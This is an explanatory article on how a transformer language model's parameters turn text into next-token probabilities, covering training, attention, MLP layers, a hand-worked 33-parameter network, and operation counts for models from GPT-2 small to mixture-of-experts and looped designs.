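# How a transformer's weights produce its predictions, and why they are hard to read

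## What are a transformer's parameters, and where do they come from?

A transformer language model is a computer program that takes text and calculates how probable each possible next word or word-fragment is. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 for machine translation, and the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT descend from it. The calculation is mostly multiplication and addition. Many of the numbers it uses are fixed. These are the model's parameters, which the developer keeps in a file. Anyone who has the file can print every number in it, but working out what the numbers do is much harder, partly because of what a parameter is and how it gets its value.

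### Tokens, vectors and dot products

A transformer processes text in units called tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a single symbol. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, illustrate the ways to split text with the sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." Splitting it into characters gives a long sequence of 36 tokens. Splitting it into words gives only 7, but the vocabulary then has to hold every English word and has no entry for a new one. Developers now compromise by giving common words their own tokens and splitting rarer words into segments such as "cious" or "pre". Each token has an ID number. Thomas notes in *How do LLMs work?* (2025) that "cat" is 9246 in the vocabulary of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. Token 9247 is "upset" with a space in front. The IDs are only labels, so a number between them, such as 9246.5, has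 no meaning.

Arithmetic on the IDs is useless because they are only labels, so the program replaces each ID with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. For example, (2, −1, 3) is a vector of length three. The smallest GPT-2 uses vectors of length 768. To compare two vectors of the same length, the program takes their dot product by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. The dot product of (3, 1) and (2, 1) is 3×2 + 1×1 = 7, while that of (3, 1) and (−2, 1) is 3×(−2) + 1×1 = −5. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) treats the dot product as a similarity score, which is higher when two vectors are more alike.

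A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and multiplying a matrix by a vector means taking the dot product of each row with the vector. For example, if the matrix has rows (0.5, 1) and (−2, 0) and the vector is (4, 3), the first row gives 0.5×4 + 1×3 = 5 and the second gives −2×4 + 0×3 = −8, so the result is (5, −8).

Suppose this is one small step inside a model. The four numbers in the matrix are parameters. Training set them, and they no longer change. The numbers 4, 3, 5 and −8 are activations, which the program calculates while it processes a particular text. Another text might produce (1, 0) in place of (4, 3), and the same matrix would turn that into (0.5, −2). All four parameters are also weights, because each multiplies an activation. Some models also have parameters called biases, which the program adds. A bias of (1, 1) would change the result (5, −8) to (6, −7). Most parameters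 are weights, and in everyday use people call the whole set "the weights".

### One function for every text

The whole model fits into one line of notation:

p = f(x; θ)

Here x is the sequence of tokens, θ (theta) stands for all the parameters, and p is the next-token distribution, a list of probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary, that sum to one. The semicolon separates the input, which varies, from the parameters, which stay fixed. A recipe and a page of Python code are different values of x, but θ is the same for both. Phuong and Hutter use almost the same notation. Their function returns a distribution for every position at once, so a text of ten tokens yields ten predictions, and only the last is for a token that is not already in the text.

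The function outputs a probability distribution over tokens. Choosing a token from it is a separate step called sampling, which Phuong and Hutter write as its own algorithm that calls the model. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The sampling program draws at random and chooses the first token about four times in five. Users can often change these probabilities with a setting called temperature, written τ. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At τ = 0.5, it squares 0.8 and 0.2 to get 0.64 and 0.04, then rescales them to about 0.94 and 0.06. As τ approaches zero, the probability of choosing the more likely token approaches one. After choosing a token, the program appends it to x and runs the function again.

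None of this changes θ, so a model can give two different answers to the same question with the same parameters, and even with the same distribution for the first token. The distribution is better evidence of what a parameter contributes than a single reply is.

### How parameters mediate a prediction

A transformer's parameters determine how it turns an input into an output, while its activations carry information about the particular text. The text affects the prediction only through arithmetic that uses the parameters. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, somebody walks along a pond and notices trees along the bank. The vector that the program looks up for "bank" consists of parameters, and it would be the same in a text about a loan. A few steps later, the activations at that position differ between the two texts because the program has mixed in information from the earlier words,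 using the same weights for both texts.

California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". "Helps" is accurate because no parameter determines an output alone. In the small matrix above, the entry −2 means that each unit of the first input lowers the second output by 2. This rule is the same for every text, but when the first input is 0, the weight contributes nothing.

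*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares the parameters to a compiled computer program, which a machine can run but people can hardly read. In this comparison, the activations are the computer's memory, and the network's architecture, the fixed layout of its calculations, is the processor. Olah points out that a line of code such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what x and y are. Programmers use variable names to explain this, but compiling a program usually removes them, and a neural network never had any. So a weight of −2 specifies exactly how one activation affects another, but it doesn't show whether the first activation relates to plural nouns, French, or something people have no word for.

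### Short code, many numbers

The code needed to use the parameters is short. In February 2026, Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, a complete GPT-type model in 200 lines of Python that need no outside libraries. (GPT is OpenAI's family of transformers, but the name is also used for the general design.) Those 200 lines include loading the data, training the model and generating text with it. The central function takes about 35 lines. In the code, Karpathy describes the model as "a function mapping tokens and parameters to logits over what comes next". Logits are raw scores that a further step turns into probabilities.

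His model works on first names, with one letter per token. Its vocabulary has 27 tokens: the 26 letters and a marker for the beginning and end of a name. The model has 4,192 parameters, in nine matrices. The first matrix holds a vector of 16 numbers for each of the 27 tokens, which makes 432 parameters. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters.

Karpathy's older project *nanoGPT* defines a full-size GPT-2 in about 300 lines of code. The same code produces gibberish when its parameters are random numbers and becomes GPT-2 when it loads the parameters that OpenAI trained.

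Working products need far more code than this. Even *nanochat* (2025), Karpathy's small imitation of ChatGPT with its own web page, has around 8,000 lines, and a company that serves millions of users has to spread the arithmetic over many processors and keep it fast. Commercial models also vary the design, for example in how they encode a word's position. Karpathy reviews these differences and holds that none alters the core algorithm. If he is right, the code explains very little of what a particular model can do. Two models with the same architecture and vocabulary differ only in the values of θ, so those values must be the reason if one handles organic chemistry and the other produces noise. Similarly, in Olah's comparison, a processor's manual doesn't explain what a spreadsheet program does.

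### How training sets the values

Every parameter in *microgpt* starts as a random number close to zero. At this stage the model gives each of the 27 tokens a probability of about 1 in 27, whatever the text. During training, the program repeatedly takes a name from its list of 32,000, such as "emma", and has the model predict each letter from the ones before it. The model predicts "e" from the start marker, "m" from "e", and so on to the end marker. Nobody has to label the data because it already contains the right answers. This kind of training involves no sampling.

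The program scores the predictions with the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. If it gave the correct tokens at two positions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the losses there would be 0.69 and 1.39, and their average 1.04. A model that gave 27 tokens equal probability would have a loss of about 3.3, which is where *microgpt*'s loss begins.

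Next the program needs to know which way to move each parameter. The gradient supplies this: for every parameter, it is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter alone rose a little. Karpathy has a worked example with two parameters, a = 2 and b = 3, and a loss of a×b + a, which comes to 8. Raising a by 0.001 raises the loss by 0.004, so the gradient for a is 4. For b it is 2. Training moves each parameter a small step against its gradient, and the rule is

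θ ← θ − η · ∇loss(θ)

where ∇loss(θ) is the list of all the gradients and η (eta), the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With η = 0.01, a falls to 1.96 and b to 2.98, and the loss drops from 8 to about 7.80. In a real model the chain from parameter to loss is much longer, but it still consists of simple operations such as addition and multiplication. A method known as backpropagation starts from the loss and works backwards through them, multiplying the rates of change along each path and adding up the paths, and so finds the gradients for all the parameters in one sweep. In practice developers mostly use a refinement of the rule called Adam, which adjusts the step for each parameter according to its recent gradients.

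*microgpt* goes through the cycle 1,000 times, which takes about a minute on a laptop, and the loss falls from 3.3 to around 2.37. The typical (geometric mean) probability it gives the right letter rises from under 4% to about 9%. Names are hard to predict letter by letter, but the trained model now produces plausible ones such as "karia" and "alerin". Large models go through the same kind of cycle on trillions of tokens of text. Developers then change the values in θ further by training the model on selected conversations, and after that on its own answers, which people or other programs have scored.

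People choose the size of the matrices, the data, the learning rate and the number of steps, but nobody chooses the value of an individual parameter. During its minute of training, *microgpt* makes up to 4.2 million separate adjustments to its parameters, each calculated only to lower the loss on the current name. The final values also depend on chance. Karpathy's code sets the seed of its random number generator to 42, and a different seed would have given different starting values and, almost certainly, a different final set of 4,192 numbers.

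The trained model picks up regularities, such as that names often begin with a consonant and that "q" and "u" tend to go together. Neither rule appears in the code, and the training procedure does not record which parameters encode it or what any parameter is for. According to Thomas, people designed the calculations and can explain them, but researchers do not yet understand in any depth why one set of values predicts text better than another.

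## How do the parameters turn a text into next-token probabilities?

The function f(x; θ) is a fixed series of steps. The program turns each token into a vector, changes that vector in one layer after another, and compares the result with every token in the vocabulary. One run through these steps is called a forward pass. Some steps multiply by matrices set during training, while others have no parameters, so training doesn't change them.

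Most of the steps go back to *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). Its translation model had one half for the source sentence and another for the translation. Language models keep only the second half and have grown much larger. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. One of them, called 32B for its roughly 32 billion parameters, is a useful modern example. It has 64 layers, vectors of length 5,120 (the model's width, written d) and a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens.

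### Embeddings and positions

The embedding matrix E has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The program copies out the row for each token in the text:

xᵢ = E[tᵢ]

where tᵢ is the ID of the token at position i. In the 32B model, E holds 250,624 × 5,120 parameters, or 1.28 billion, although any one text uses only the rows for its own tokens.

Copying a row of the matrix E gives the same result as multiplying E by a vector that has a 1 at the token's ID and 0 everywhere else. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 15* (2025) shows this with a four-token vocabulary, where the zeros cancel every row but one. The lookup is therefore a matrix multiplication that skips the multiplications by zero, and training can calculate gradients for E as for any other matrix.

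The row for "dog" is the same wherever "dog" appears in the text. This becomes a problem in attention, which adds up contributions from different positions, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) proves more generally that shuffling the inputs to attention shuffles its outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. A model with a single attention layer and no information about position would make the same prediction after "dog bites man." as after "man bites dog."

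Vaswani and colleagues dealt with this by adding a second vector to each embedding, made of sine and cosine waves of different lengths. The formula for the waves is fixed, so this adds no parameters. GPT-2 instead has a learned matrix P with one row per position:

xᵢ = E[tᵢ] + P[i]

Vaswani and colleagues also tried learned positions and got nearly identical results. With learned positions, however, P has no row for a position beyond the longest text the developers planned for. Most current models use rotary positions, which they apply during attention instead of adding them to the embedding.

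### The residual stream and normalisation

From here on, each position has its own running vector of length d, called the residual stream. Jurafsky and Martin credit this way of describing the model to Elhage and colleagues. It starts as the embedding. Each layer (or "block") then makes two additions to it:

r ← r + Attention(norm(r))

r ← r + MLP(norm(r))

The additions have no parameters, and they don't erase anything directly, though a later layer can add a vector that cancels an earlier one. A model with 64 layers makes 128 additions at each position, so its final vector is the sum of the embedding and 128 outputs. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the stream mostly represents the current token in the early layers and the next token by the end.

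"Norm" stands for normalisation, which rescales the copy of the vector that goes into each calculation and leaves the stream itself alone. Without it, the numbers could grow or shrink from layer to layer until training became unstable. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm:

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of x, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The vectors γ and β, each of length d, are parameters. Most current models use the simpler RMSNorm, which leaves out μ and β and divides by the root mean square of the entries:

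RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √(mean of the squared entries + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For x = (1, 7), the mean of the squares is 25, so with γ = (1, 1) the result is (0.2, 1.4). The vector (10, 70) gives the same result, because only the direction of the vector survives. Dropping the mean seems to cost little. *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization* (2026), on converting old models to the newer design, derives that the best γ for the new RMSNorm is simply the old LayerNorm's γ, provided that the activations average close to zero and are roughly symmetric.

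Vaswani and colleagues normalised after each addition. Developers now usually normalise before each calculation, as in the two lines above. This works better but requires one extra normalisation after the last layer.

### Attention

Attention is the only step that moves information from one position to another. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The next words might be "was too tired", where "it" refers to the chicken, or "was too wide", where "it" refers to the road. To predict the next words, the model needs information about both nouns at the position of "it".

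An attention head is a unit that does this with four learned matrices. Three of them turn the normalised vector at each position into shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ  kᵢ = W_K xᵢ  vᵢ = W_V xᵢ

(xᵢ now means the normalised vector at position i.) The program compares the query at the current position with the key at each position up to and including it, using the dot product:

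sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d_k

where d_k is the length of the queries and keys. Vaswani and colleagues explain the division with a short calculation. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. The 32B model has d_k = 128, so undivided scores would have a standard deviation of about 11. With scores that far apart, the next step would give almost everything to one position, and the gradients would be too small to learn from. Dividing by √d_k brings the standard deviation back to 1.

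That next step is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ))

A score that is higher by 1 gets about 2.7 times the share. The sum stops at position i because a model that predicts the next token must not use that token. In practice, the program calculates the scores for all pairs of positions at once and sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into zeros. This is called causal masking, and it lets training collect a prediction from every position in one forward pass.

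The shares aᵢⱼ for a text make up the head's attention pattern. Many papers call them "attention weights", which is confusing because they are activations. The parameters are in the matrices. Finally, the head adds up the values in proportion to the shares, and its output matrix W_O turns the sum back into a vector of length d that can join the residual stream:

headᵢ = W_O (aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢᵢvᵢ)

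So W_Q and W_K determine which positions a head takes information from, while W_V and W_O determine how it transforms that information. The dot products between queries and keys, the division, the mask, the softmax and the weighted sum have no parameters.

Each layer has many heads, each with its own query matrix, and adds all their outputs to the stream. Vaswani and colleagues used 8 heads per layer. The 32B model has 64 in each of its 64 layers, or 4,096 in total.

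It also uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Its 64 query heads share 8 sets, so the program stores far fewer keys and values.

*Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) describes how rotary position embedding splits a query or key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Suppose one pair turns by 30 degrees per position and is (1, 0) in both the query and the key before rotation. With the query at position 5 and the key at position 3, the pairs turn by 150 and 90 degrees. They are then 60 degrees apart, so their dot product is 0.5. It is also 0.5 at positions 105 and 103, because position affects the dot product only through the distance between the tokens. Different pairs turn by different angles per position, and a formula sets these angles, so rotation adds no parameters.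 Some designs rotate only part of each head. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026), for example, rotates only the first 64 dimensions in the layers that cover the whole text.

Attention is also the part of the design that developers now agree on least. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 58 published architectures, and 17 of the 27 from 2026 combine two or more kinds of attention or memory. Developers often combine ordinary attention with a layer that compresses all earlier text into a state of fixed size, rather than keeping a key and a value for every token. But all eleven leading open-weight models in the paper's September 2026 comparison can still retrieve information from individual tokens. The largest K2-Horizon model uses grouped-query attention over the full text.

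### The MLP layer

The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, and also called the feedforward layer) works on one position at a time, with the same weights at every position. In the original design it multiplies by one matrix, applies a simple function to each entry, and multiplies by another matrix:

MLP(x) = W_out ReLU(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

ReLU has no parameters. It replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. The two matrices and the two bias vectors are learned, although many recent models omit the biases.

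One row of W_in, its bias and the matching column of W_out form a neuron. The neuron takes the dot product of its input weights with x and adds its bias. If the result is negative, the neuron contributes nothing. If it is 3, the neuron adds three times its output weights to the residual stream. The original transformer had 2,048 neurons per layer. The 32B model has 26,624 per layer, or about 1.7 million altogether.

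Without ReLU, the layer's thousands of neurons could do nothing that a single d × d matrix couldn't (biases aside), because multiplying by W_in and then by W_out has the same effect as multiplying by one matrix.

GPT-2 replaces ReLU with a smoother curve called GELU. Most current models go further and use a gated MLP, usually the type known as SwiGLU, which *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) writes as:

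MLP(x) = W_down [SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x]

SiLU(z) is z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), another smooth relative of ReLU. Each neuron now multiplies two dot products, so one can amplify or suppress the other. This takes three learned matrices instead of two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that developers compensate for the third matrix by reducing the number of neurons from 4d to 8d/3, which keeps the total at 8d² weights. It also reports a gain of 1–2% on language-modelling benchmarks for the same amount of arithmetic. Some developers don't make this reduction, and the 32B model has 5.2 neurons for each dimension of its width.

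Some large models also divide the MLP layer into many smaller ones, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Most layers of the largest K2-Horizon model have 192 experts, from which a learned selection step picks 8 for each token, plus one expert that processes every token.

### Unembedding and softmax

After the last layer and the final normalisation, the program takes the dot product of the vector h at each position with a vector for every token in the vocabulary. These vectors are the rows of the unembedding matrix U, and the results are the logits:

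z = U h

A second softmax, again without parameters, turns the logits into the next-token distribution:

p(t) = exp(z_t) / (sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary)

Only differences between logits matter, since adding 10 to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. (The temperature setting described earlier amounts to dividing the logits by τ before this step.)

Vaswani and colleagues used the same matrix for E and U, as GPT-2 does. The 2025 post *Writing an LLM from scratch* illustrates why this makes sense using BERT, an older Google transformer. It multiplies BERT's embeddings of the six words in "to be or not to be" by the embedding matrix, with no layers in between. For each word, the highest score among the 30,522 tokens goes to the word itself. So without the layers, the model would tend to repeat the current token, and the layers have to move the vector towards the next one.

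All the K2-Horizon models keep E and U separate. Together, the two matrices make up less than 1% of the parameters in the largest model, but a quarter in the model called 3.7B.

### A network with 33 parameters

A very small network can illustrate this computation with numbers. It has three tokens, A, B and C, vectors of length two, and one layer with one attention head and one neuron. It leaves out normalisation and positions. The parameters below were chosen by hand, not by training, to keep the arithmetic short.

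| Part | Values | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding matrix E | A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (1, 1) | 6 |
| Query matrix W_Q | rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) | 4 |
| Key, value and output matrices | each has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 12 |
| Neuron | input weights (1, 1), bias −1, output weights (1, 1) | 5 |
| Unembedding matrix U | same values as E, in a separate matrix | 6 |

A matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) is an identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The entry 2 in W_Q already includes the division by √d_k.

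Suppose the text is "A B" and the network has to predict the third token. The residual stream at the second position starts as the embedding of B, (0, 1). Multiplying it by W_Q gives the query (2, 0). The keys are just the embeddings, (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, so the scores are:

A: 2×1 + 0×0 = 2  B: 2×0 + 0×1 = 0

Since e² is 7.389 and e⁰ is 1, the softmax gives A a share of 7.389/8.389 = 0.881 and B the remaining 0.119. The values are also the embeddings, so the head's output is:

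0.881 × (1, 0) + 0.119 × (0, 1) = (0.881, 0.119)

Adding this to (0, 1) gives a residual stream of (0.881, 1.119). The second position now holds information about A that its own embedding lacked.

The neuron's input weights are both 1, so it adds the two entries and its bias: 0.881 + 1.119 − 1 = 1. This is positive, so the neuron is on and adds 1 × (1, 1) to the stream, which becomes (1.881, 2.119).

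The logits are the dot products of this vector with the three rows of U. Because the vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too, and it's possible to see where it came from:

| Contribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Attention head | 0.881 | 0.119 | 1 |
| Neuron | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Logit** | **1.881** | **2.119** | **4.000** |
| **Probability** | **9.4%** | **12.0%** | **78.6%** |

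The network assigns C a probability of about 79%. If C comes next, the loss is −log 0.786, or 0.24 nats. Half of C's logit comes from the neuron, so removing the neuron would reduce C's probability considerably.

### Where a weight's effect depends on the text

Between the embeddings and the logits of this network, there are only two places where the effect of a weight depends on the text.

One is the attention pattern. If the text is "B B" instead of "A B", the query at the second position is still (2, 0), but both keys are now (0, 1) and both scores are 0, so each position gets a share of one half. The value and output matrices haven't changed, but their output for the first position is now weighted by 0.5 rather than 0.881. The shares also depend on the number of tokens. In "A A B", the last position gives each A a share of 0.468, a little over half of what the single A got, although the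 vectors for A and B are the same as before.

The other is whether a neuron is on. In this network the neuron is always on, because the sum of the two entries is at least 2 for every possible text and the bias subtracts only 1. If the bias were −2.5, the neuron would get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 on "A B" and stay off, so its output weights would have no effect on the prediction. On "C B", the head passes on the larger embedding of C, so the neuron would get 2.881 − 2.5 = 0.381 and its output weights would affect the prediction.

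Once the attention pattern and the state of the neuron are known, the remaining computation from embeddings to logits is linear, so a chain of matrices can be multiplied into one. Real models complicate this a little. Normalisation divides each vector by a number that depends on the text, gated neurons have a continuous range of states instead of ReLU's on and off, and a model with experts skips most of their weights for any given token. The larger difference is scale, as the 32B model has 4,096 attention patterns and about 1.7 million neuron activations at every position.

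## How many operations does one prediction take?

The network with 33 parameters needs fewer than a hundred arithmetic operations to make a prediction. For a full-size model, we can count the operations from little more than the dimensions of its matrices. GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2, is long out of date, but its dimensions are all public. It has 12 layers, a width of 768, 3,072 neurons per layer, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and learned vectors for 1,024 positions.

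### The parameters of GPT-2 small

| Part | Calculation | Parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 50,257 × 768 | 38,597,376 | 31.0% |
| Position embeddings | 1,024 × 768 | 786,432 | 0.6% |
| Attention | 12 × (4 × 768 × 768 + 4 × 768) | 28,348,416 | 22.8% |
| MLP layers | 12 × (2 × 768 × 3,072 + 3,072 + 768) | 56,669,184 | 45.5% |
| Normalisation | 25 × 2 × 768 | 38,400 | 0.03% |
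| **Total** | | **124,439,808** | |

Each layer has 12 attention heads, whose query matrices stack into a single 768 × 768 matrix. The key, value and output matrices do the same, so attention has 4d² weights per layer. The MLP has 8d², because each of its two matrices has 4d × d weights. The smaller terms in the brackets are biases.

Token embeddings take up almost a third of the model's parameters, even though GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. The share is smaller in larger models because the embedding matrix grows in proportion to the width, while the matrices in the layers grow with its square, and larger models also have more layers. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, *The Mathematics of Transformers* (Kanari, 2025) estimates about 56 billion parameters in attention and 116 billion in the MLP layers. Embedding and unembedding together have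 only 1.2 billion.

### Two operations per weight

Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition to a running total. Jared Kaplan and colleagues popularised this estimate in a 2020 paper on scaling laws, and developers still count this way. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its own models, gives 6hd operations for running one expert on one token. The expert consists of three matrices with h × d weights each, so this is two operations per weight.

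The count includes only the GPT-2 parameters that the program uses in matrix multiplications. Biases and position vectors need just an addition, and looking up an embedding is copying, which takes no arithmetic. The token embedding matrix does count once, because the program multiplies by it at the end to get the logits. That leaves 123.5 million weights, which at two operations each makes 247 million operations per token.

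Attention also does some arithmetic that involves no weights. In each layer, the program compares the current query with the key at each of n positions. Over all the heads together, that takes d multiplications and about d additions per position. Adding up the values in proportion to their shares takes the same again. With L layers, the total is

4 · n · d · L

which for n = 1,024 comes to about 38 million operations. The rest of the forward pass (softmax, GELU, normalisation and biases) adds less than 1%.

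A person doing one operation per second, without sleeping, would need almost eight years to do the 247 million operations that produce the probabilities for a single token. If the text filled all 1,024 positions, it would take about nine years.

This count assumes that the program has kept the keys and values of the earlier tokens in memory, in the KV cache. At the start of a conversation the cache is empty, so every token of the prompt has to go through all the layers. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, GPT-2 small needs about 188 billion operations before it can predict the first new token. Each token after that takes about 284 million.

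Multiplying by the weights takes the same number of operations for every token, but attention takes more as the text gets longer. In a model of GPT-2's dimensions, attention would start to take more operations than the weights at about 6,700 tokens. GPT-2 can't process texts that long, but developers now build models for texts of a million tokens.

### Models that use a fraction of their parameters

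GPT-2 uses every weight in its layers for every token, but the largest open-weight models of 2026 use only some of theirs. They divide their MLP layers into experts, a design called mixture of experts. In most layers, a small learned matrix called the router scores the experts for each token, and the program runs only those with the highest scores.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, each with 384 experts that a router chooses from and one more that runs for every token. The model's width is 7,168 and each expert has 3,072 neurons, so one expert has 3 × 7,168 × 3,072 weights, or 66 million. Together, the experts hold about 1.55 trillion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters. For each token, the router picks 6 experts per layer. Including the one that always runs, each token uses 427 experts across the model, with 28 billion weights in total. Attention and the remaining parts bring the total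 to 49 billion parameters per token by DeepSeek's count, or about 98 billion operations.

In DeepSeek's first three layers, a fixed formula picks the experts, rather than learned scores. The formula uses only the token's ID, so the same token always gets the same experts.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI makes an even larger model, Kimi K3, which Kimi (2026) announced as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. According to its model card, K3 has 93 layers, and all but one of them have 896 experts. For each token, each of those layers runs 16 of the 896, plus 2 experts that always run. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token.

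| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Operations per token, without attention scores | At one per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 124 million | 247 million | 8 years |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 98 billion | 3,100 years |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 208 billion | 6,600 years |

Kimi K3 has over 22,000 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small but needs only about 840 times as many operations per token.

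DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, but over a long text, far more than that have some effect on the next token. The prediction also draws on the keys and values of all the earlier tokens, which the program calculated with other experts. The operator also has to keep all 1.6 trillion parameters in memory, since the program may use any of them for the next token.

The formula 4·n·d·L doesn't apply to these models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 128 heads in each layer, with queries and keys of length 512. If every head used all the earlier tokens in a million-token text, attention would take about 16 trillion operations per new token, more than 160 times as many as the weights require. DeepSeek avoids this by compressing the cache. In about half the layers, the program merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry and selects the 1,024 entries that look most relevant.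 In the others, it merges 128 tokens at a time and uses all the entries. The most recent 128 tokens are also available uncompressed. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, at a million tokens, a new token takes 27% as many operations as in the previous model, although the new model uses more parameters per token (49 billion against 37 billion).

The company went further with the smaller model described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which has 552 billion parameters in its main network. It uses 16 billion parameters for each token it writes but only 8 billion for each token it reads. The upper 20 of its 40 layers take their keys and values for distant tokens from the output of layer 20, so most tokens of a prompt can stop after that layer. Another 196 billion parameters are in lookup tables, where the program reads a few entries for each token, much as it does with embeddings.

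By DeepSeek's count, the new model needs only a quarter more computation per written token when the text grows from about 4,000 tokens to a million. The count is weighted by precision, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as half an operation on 16-bit numbers, and one on 4-bit numbers as a quarter. It therefore measures the load on the hardware better than the number of multiplications a person would have to do.

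### Models that use the same parameters several times

A looped transformer sends its activations through the same layers more than once. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, explains the idea with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026. It has 22 layers. After the last one, the program feeds the result back into the first and runs all 22 again with the same weights. The model therefore does as much arithmetic as a 44-layer model, though its file stores the weights for only 22 layers.

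So the rule has to be two operations each time the program uses a weight. About a quarter of Nanbeige's 3 billion parameters are in the embedding and unembedding matrices, which are outside the loop. The other 2.25 billion take 4.5 billion operations per pass. With the unembedding, two passes take nearly 10 billion operations, compared with just over 5 billion for one. Reusing the weights doesn't shrink the KV cache either, because the activations differ on the second pass and give different keys and values. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between the passes, but the model got worse.

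Other designs loop more. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times. A 3.5-billion-parameter research model from 2025 has two ordinary layers, then a loop of four layers, then two more ordinary layers, and whoever runs it chooses the number of loops. It applies 36 layers per token with 8 loops and 260 with 64. The number of operations per prediction therefore depends on the number of loops chosen, and can't be worked out from the parameters alone.

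Raschka also reviews research on what the extra arithmetic achieves. In one set of experiments from 2025, looping barely changed how much information a model could memorise but improved its answers to multi-step maths problems. This suggests that the number of parameters limits how much a model can store, while the number of operations affects what it can work out from the stored information. In a September 2026 comparison, looped and ordinary models had the same number of parameters and used about the same arithmetic per token. The looped models needed an estimated 7–18% less training computation to reach the same loss.

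### What is known about closed models

Counts like these rely on dimensions that the developer has published. For closed models, there is often only rumour, as with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Two days before its release in 2026, the news site The Information reported that it was a looped model. Latent Space, a newsletter whose writers had early access, then called it "lightly looped" without giving a source. Raschka thinks the report is probably right, but he noted in September that OpenAI had not confirmed it.

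OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of the computation in its current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka points out that this would also fit a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers. OpenAI never published the depth of GPT-4, so we can't work out the depth of the current models from this comparison. Depth alone also wouldn't give the number of operations, which depends on the width and on how many experts the model uses as well.

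### Why the order of additions matters

Because computers round numbers, the program that calculates f(x; θ) can give several distributions for the same text, although the function itself gives exactly one. Most of the numbers in the calculation are stored in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Bfloat16, a common format for language models, keeps between two and three decimal digits.

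Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, it gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding 1000 gives the exact answer, 1008, which it rounds to 1010. In GPT-2 small, each entry of an MLP layer's output is a sum of 3,072 products, which can be added in a great many orders.

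Commercial models give varying answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where chance should play no part. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) rejects the common explanation that a graphics processor (GPU) does many additions at once and combines them in whatever order they finish. When the company's researchers repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. A typical forward pass has no step in which the order of additions depends on which part of the processor finishes first.

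They attribute the differences to how many other requests the server is handling. To save time, a server processes many people's requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the service is. The software picks the fastest way to organise the sums for each batch size. With a large batch, each GPU core can calculate whole dot products by itself. With a small one, many cores would be idle, so the software may split a dot product among several cores and add up the partial sums. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the last digits of the result. The number of other requests can affect a user's answer in this way, although no information passes from one user's text to another's.

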